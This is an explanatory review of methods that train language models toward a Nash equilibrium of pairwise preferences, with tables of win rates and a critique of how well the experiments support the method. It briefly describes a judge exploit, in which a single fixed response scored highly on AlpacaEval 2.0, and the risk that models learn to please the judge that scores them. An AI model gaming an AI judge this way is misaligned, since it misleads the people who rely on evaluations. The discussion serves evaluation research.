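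Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model switches between several consistent rankings, much as Regenwetter and co-authors suggested people do. They interpret the model's switching as a sign of plural preferences. However, their method also needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two US cities has more people, although this is a question of fact and only one ranking is correct.

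### Which cycles call for an equilibrium

When a cycle comes from disagreement between people, each majority in it reflects real preferences, so there is no error to correct. A Nash equilibrium is a natural choice in this case because no alternative beats it on average.

With a flawed judge, a correct ranking may exist and the cycle may be an error. Suppose A is the best answer and C the worst. The judge prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, but mistakenly prefers C to A 60% of the time. The equilibrium plays A two thirds of the time and B and C one sixth each, so one wrong entry in the matrix makes the system give its worst answer to one user in six on average. If the judge's errors about city populations formed a cycle at the top, the equilibrium would be a lottery over several cities, even though only one is the largest. It makes more sense to improve the judge than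 to play the equilibrium, for instance by averaging its verdicts over both orders of the answers or checking them against people's verdicts.

A single person's cycle could belong in either category. If someone's taste in music changes from day to day, a mixture suits that person as well as it suits a crowd. If the person overlooks small differences, as Tversky suspected, comparing the options more carefully would help more than a mixture.

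### How often the top options form a cycle

For large groups of people choosing among a few options, the data support a cycle rate of about 1% or less. Only 17 of the 2,189 elections and election surveys in the table above lack a Condorcet winner, and at least one of those is probably a sampling error. Higher rates are plausible for small groups with many options, but the 26% for internet polls overestimates cycles because it includes ties. The pooled votes on language models show no cycle at the top. There is no good estimate for human judgments of single answers to a prompt, which matter most for training. The rates for AI judges are a poor substitute because they mix real differences in taste with the judge's errors.

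An equilibrium and a score model can choose differently even without a cycle, and in elections this is the more common case. Barbaro and Kurella found that 93.4% of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners. A fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks the Borda winner first when all pairs are compared equally often, so in these surveys its choice would differ from the equilibrium's in about one election in 15. In most of those elections, the equilibrium puts all its probability on the Condorcet winner.

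## Experiments that train models toward the equilibrium

Most experiments that train language models toward an equilibrium follow the same design. Researchers start with an instruction-following model and choose a judge, either a preference model fitted to human comparisons or a larger language model. In each round, the model writes several answers to every prompt, the judge compares them, and an update makes the ones it prefers more likely. After several rounds, the researchers measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of other models.

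Models trained this way usually win most of these comparisons. There is much less evidence that they win because of the equilibrium objective, since the experiments often also change the training data, the number of rounds or the judge.

### Summaries trained with Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarising online posts. They fitted a preference model and a *reward model*, which scores each summary by itself, to the same 92,820 human comparisons. Each model had three billion parameters. On test pairs, the preference model matched people's choices about 78% of the time and the reward model about 76%.

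They then trained a smaller language model for 10,000 steps with each method. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) used the reward model, and the game-based methods used the preference model. Nash-MD trains the model against a blend of its current and starting versions, and they varied the weights of the two. For each match, they used PaLM 2 Large, a bigger model not used in training, to compare 2,000 pairs of summaries, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

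| Weight on the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
| 100% (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

The version with a weight of 12.5% also beat every other model in the study. But the win rate drops to 51.9% at the next setting and then rises again. These changes are larger than the margin of error, so differences between training runs may matter a lot. Picking the best of eight settings after seeing the results also makes the method look better than it is.

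*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical overview, quotes the 59.8% figure as the win rate of this approach over RLHF. Munos and colleagues cautioned that a fair comparison is difficult because the two approaches learn from different judges. They wrote that they wanted to show how to implement the method, not that it was superior.

Their results also depend heavily on the judge. By the measure used in training, the best Nash-MD model scored 76.9% against RLHF and plain self-play scored 74.1%. With PaLM 2 as the judge, self-play narrowly lost to RLHF. Part of the drop may come from the penalty for straying from the starting model, which is included in the training measure but not in the PaLM 2 evaluation.

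Another variant kept a moving average of the network's weights, which takes little compute, as a substitute for the average strategy in the regret theorems. The results support averaging only weakly, since the averaged network beat the final one 65.9% of the time in one setting but only 48.0% in another.

### Self-play on chat prompts

In 2024, several groups applied self-play to general chat prompts, using methods such as SPPO, INPO and Direct Nash Optimization (DNO). A common test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the test also reports a *length-controlled* win rate, which uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if length had no influence.

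*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the published figures. DNO brought a model with seven billion parameters to a length-controlled win rate of 33% against GPT-4 Turbo, which also rated the training answers and supplied examples of good ones. INPO reached 42.6% with a Llama 3 model of eight billion parameters. SimPO, a score-based method that doesn't involve a game, reached 44.7% with another version of the same model. The starting models differ, so these figures don't show which method is best, but they don't suggest that a high score requires a game.

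Tsai and colleagues also rebuilt DNO from its published description and ran it on two open models in 2024. For each prompt, the model wrote five answers, and GPT-4o added a sixth and scored all six from 0 to 6. The researchers treated answers with at least 5 points as winners and usually paired them with answers at least two points lower. Each of the three rounds used new prompts and reused some pairs from earlier rounds.

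The main baseline was *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers and assumes that every answer has a hidden score. "Offline" DPO uses a fixed collection of answers, which here were written by other models. The table gives win rates against GPT-4o, which also served as the judge.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
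|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, offline DPO | 37.0% | 37.6% | 2,173 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DNO | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.4% | 39.9% | 1,873 |
| Mistral 7B before training | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
| Mistral 7B, offline DPO | 7.1% | 5.9% | 1,465 |
| Mistral 7B, DNO | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |

These are large gains, and the smaller Llama model overtook one with nearly nine times as many parameters. But the practical version of DNO keeps little of the game. GPT-4o gives each answer a score, so the preferences cannot form cycles. The update is the same as DPO's, so Tsai and colleagues describe the method as repeated DPO with a different way of selecting pairs. The theoretical equilibrium guarantee applies to the average of all versions of the model, which the experiments did not test.

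### Newer algorithms

More recent methods keep the same game but improve the update rule. Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on prompts about safety and compared their extragradient method with other equilibrium methods. They used a preference model of the same size to train the models, select the best checkpoints and judge the final matches. Tiapkin and colleagues trained a Gemma model of the same size with Mirror Prox. Their baselines included online DPO, which generates new answers from the current model during training.

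Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with COMAL, which repeatedly updates the reference model. They measured win rates with the same preference oracle that supplied the training comparisons.

| Method | Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extragradient | Nash-MD | 53–56% |
| Extragradient | online mirror descent | 56–58% |
| Mirror Prox | online DPO | 56.1% |
| Mirror Prox | Nash-MD | 64.0% |
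| COMAL (Llama) | repeated IPO | 60.2% |
| COMAL (Llama) | INPO | 64.2% |
| COMAL (Llama) | DPO | 78.6% |
| COMAL (Llama) | SimPO | 80.5% |

IPO is similar to DPO but doesn't assume hidden scores. With Qwen, COMAL won at least 56.8% of its comparisons against every other method.

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a model against a weighted group of its earlier versions instead of a single opponent. They argue that one opponent gives too narrow a picture of people's preferences. But an equilibrium strategy in the pairwise game wins at least half the time on average against any mixture of opponents, so extra opponents should help mainly by making training more stable.

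The experiments trained Gemma 2 9B for three rounds and used GPT-5-mini as the judge. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, controlled for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| SimPO | 55.2% | 45.0% |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% |
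| Multiplayer | 57.3% | 52.3% |

On AlpacaEval, the three game-based methods lead SimPO by only one to two points. Differences this small could be noise, since Tsai and colleagues report standard errors of up to 1.9 points for a single raw win rate on the same 805 instructions. The multiplayer method's lead of about seven points over both DPO and SimPO on Arena-Hard is more convincing, but SPPO, which also uses self-play, did worse there than the starting model. The best AlpacaEval result, 59.6%, came from a variant that gives the players different reward models and has no proof of convergence to an equilibrium.

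Training had little effect on general abilities. With the multiplayer method, the average across seven tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction following rose from 70.3% to 71.1%. Wu and colleagues also emphasise that this method scored above zero on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, while the two-player and score-based methods they compared it with did not. Its score of 3.3% corresponds to one correct answer out of 30 problems.

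*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the same idea beyond text by developing a self-play method for diffusion models, which generate images.

### Separating the objective from the training procedure

Zhou and colleagues compared two implementations of Nash-MD, one using the original policy-gradient update and the other rewriting each step as the gradient of an IPO loss. The rewritten form won 70% to 71% of its matches against the original. Both aim at the same equilibrium, yet the difference between them is larger than Nash-MD's lead over RLHF in the summarisation experiment or Mirror Prox's lead over online DPO. This suggests that the equilibrium objective is not the main reason for these gains.

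The results of Tiapkin and colleagues support the same conclusion. Of these experiments, their comparison of Mirror Prox with online DPO comes closest to testing the objective alone, because both methods learn from newly generated answers and use the same judge. Mirror Prox, an equilibrium method, won 56.1% of the time against online DPO, which is score-based, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. But online DPO beat Nash-MD, another equilibrium method, 57.9% of the time. The two equilibrium methods were further apart than either was from online DPO.

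Small training choices can matter as much as the method. Tsai and colleagues found that switching between two learning rates changed win rates against an older GPT-4 by 5 to 10 percentage points. Their versions of SPPO and online DPO ended up slightly below the untrained model. They attribute this only to limited tuning and don't count it against either method. In the COMAL experiment, a second version of INPO lost 86.1% of its matches, compared with 64.2% for the first.

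Fresh data is another likely cause. COMAL's margin over single-round DPO and SimPO is about 80%, but only 60% to 64% over repeated IPO and the better version of INPO. Like COMAL, the repeated methods learn from new answers over several rounds, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Tsai and colleagues cite Tang and co-authors, who traced the advantage of online training mainly to answers sampled from the current model.

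GPT-4o's answers also mattered in the DNO experiment. Without them, the length-controlled win rate in a separate set of runs fell from 43.9% to 37.0%, about the same as offline DPO. The DNO and DPO runs used different data and amounts of training, so the similar scores don't prove that the methods are equivalent. A better test, which Tsai and colleagues propose but did not run, would train ordinary DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round with the same number of updates. Any remaining advantage for DNO would have to come from the later rounds.

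Theory also gives a reason to doubt that the objective explains the difference. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, a broad family of objectives based on win rates have the same best solution, whatever opponent they use. Wu and colleagues took their main training preferences from a reward model, so the answer with the highest score is also the equilibrium. When the two objectives agree on the best answer, a better result has to come from how training approaches that answer or from the penalty for leaving the reference model, which can still make the solutions differ.

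A direct test would need prompts for which the judge's preferences form a cycle among the best responses. Researchers could then train two models on the same comparisons, with the same number of updates and equally careful tuning, and change only the objective. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested cyclic preferences, which are the usual argument for these methods.

### Longer answers and familiar judges

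DNO made the Llama model's answers about 70% longer and the Mistral model's more than five times as long. GPT-4o's scoring instructions did not limit length, and about 5% of the final Llama answers reached or nearly reached the program's maximum length. Answers also grew in the original DNO experiments, at least doubling in length.

The length-controlled win rate should correct for this, but nobody has checked the correction for answers this long. Without GPT-4o's example answers, the length-controlled win rate fell by 6.9 points and the raw win rate by only 0.9, so the evidence that those examples helped much depends almost entirely on the correction.

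In the main DNO runs, GPT-4o wrote the example answers, scored the candidates, judged the final test and was the opponent. A model could improve its result by learning to sound like GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues cite research by Li and co-authors that measured this favouritism at about 24% when the same model generates the training data and judges the result, and at 3% to 9% when different models from the same family do so. These figures come from other experiments, so they can't be subtracted from the DNO results.

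When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the scorer, the smaller Llama model gained 8.4 points instead of 13.6. The smaller gain could mean that GPT-4o gives better scores or that the model trained on its scores learned GPT-4o's preferences. The Mistral model kept 82% of its gain when a larger model from the same company scored the answers. At least part of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on using GPT-4o as the scorer, though GPT-4o still judged the outcome.

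A model can also score high on such tests without answering the questions. According to Tsai and colleagues, Zheng and co-authors scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 by giving the same response to every question. No one has shown that the self-play models exploit the test like this, but a win rate from an AI judge isn't enough to rule it out.

PaLM 2 and GPT-5-mini are better checks in this respect, because neither supplied the training preferences in its experiment. They are still language models, and the experiments would be more persuasive if people had judged the final answers.

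### What win rates leave out

An equilibrium strategy has to hold up against every possible opponent, but these experiments test only a few. Calculating the duality gap for a language model would require finding the best reply among an astronomical number of answers, so researchers have calculated it in small games instead. In a three-option game, Liu and colleagues found that only COMAL reached the equilibrium, while four other methods either cycled or converged elsewhere. Tiapkin and colleagues tested neural networks on randomly generated games, where Mirror Prox had the smallest gap after about 1,000 steps and online DPO diverged. Yet online DPO was competitive when they trained a language model, so results in small games don't reliably predict results for language models.

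Win rates give a lower bound on the gap. In the summarisation experiment, as judged by PaLM 2, the best Nash-MD model beats the RLHF model 59.8% of the time. This gives the Nash-MD model a score of 0.196, so the RLHF model's gap is at least twice that, or 0.39. The same calculation gives no positive lower bound for the best Nash-MD model, because none of the 13 models tested against it won more than half the time, though an untested model might.

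Training a challenger specifically to beat the finished model would be a stronger test, but the summarisation experiment shows that such training can produce a weak challenger. The model trained only to beat the starting model won 94.3% of its matches against it, fewer than any other trained model. The RLHF model, which never trained against that opponent, won 99.0%. So if training finds no strong challenger, the reason may be that the search was poor.

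The tournaments between trained models don't show a need for mixing either. The best Nash-MD model, the extragradient models and the Mirror Prox model each beat every other method in their own experiment. Zhou and colleagues do report non-transitive behaviour, in which a method called MPO usually beats Nash-MD directly but has a lower win rate than Nash-MD against the starting model. This violates strong transitivity, but it isn't a cycle, because both methods beat the starting model. Individual answers could still form cycles, since these tournaments average over many prompts.

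Varied answers wouldn't prove that a model had found a mixed equilibrium, because language models normally sample their words at random, and the penalty for leaving the reference model spreads probability over many answers even when one is clearly best. Researchers would have to show that the model divides its probability among answers that beat one another in a cycle, and in roughly the right proportions. The win rates above can't show this. Tsai and colleagues also did not measure the diversity of the sampled answers, so it is unclear whether DNO preserved variety or reduced it.

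Testing can also remove a mixture that training has produced. Tsai and colleagues generated the test answers at a temperature of 0.001, which makes the model choose the most likely next word almost every time. To test the equilibrium, researchers have to sample answers with the probabilities the model learned.

### Use in deployed models

Wu and colleagues name InstructGPT, Claude and Gemini as widely deployed systems that resulted from score-based training. The experiments above used models with at most nine billion parameters, and none of the papers describes a commercial model trained toward an equilibrium. Most of the Nash-MD team worked at Google DeepMind, but the team presented its experiment as a proof of concept. Companies could be using such methods without publishing them.

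For small models, cost is probably not the main obstacle. A three-round DNO run took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs, plus about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o. A developer who already trains in rounds on newly generated answers could try an equilibrium update with fairly small changes. Liu and colleagues report that COMAL's compute per round is within a few percent of that of the other methods they tested.
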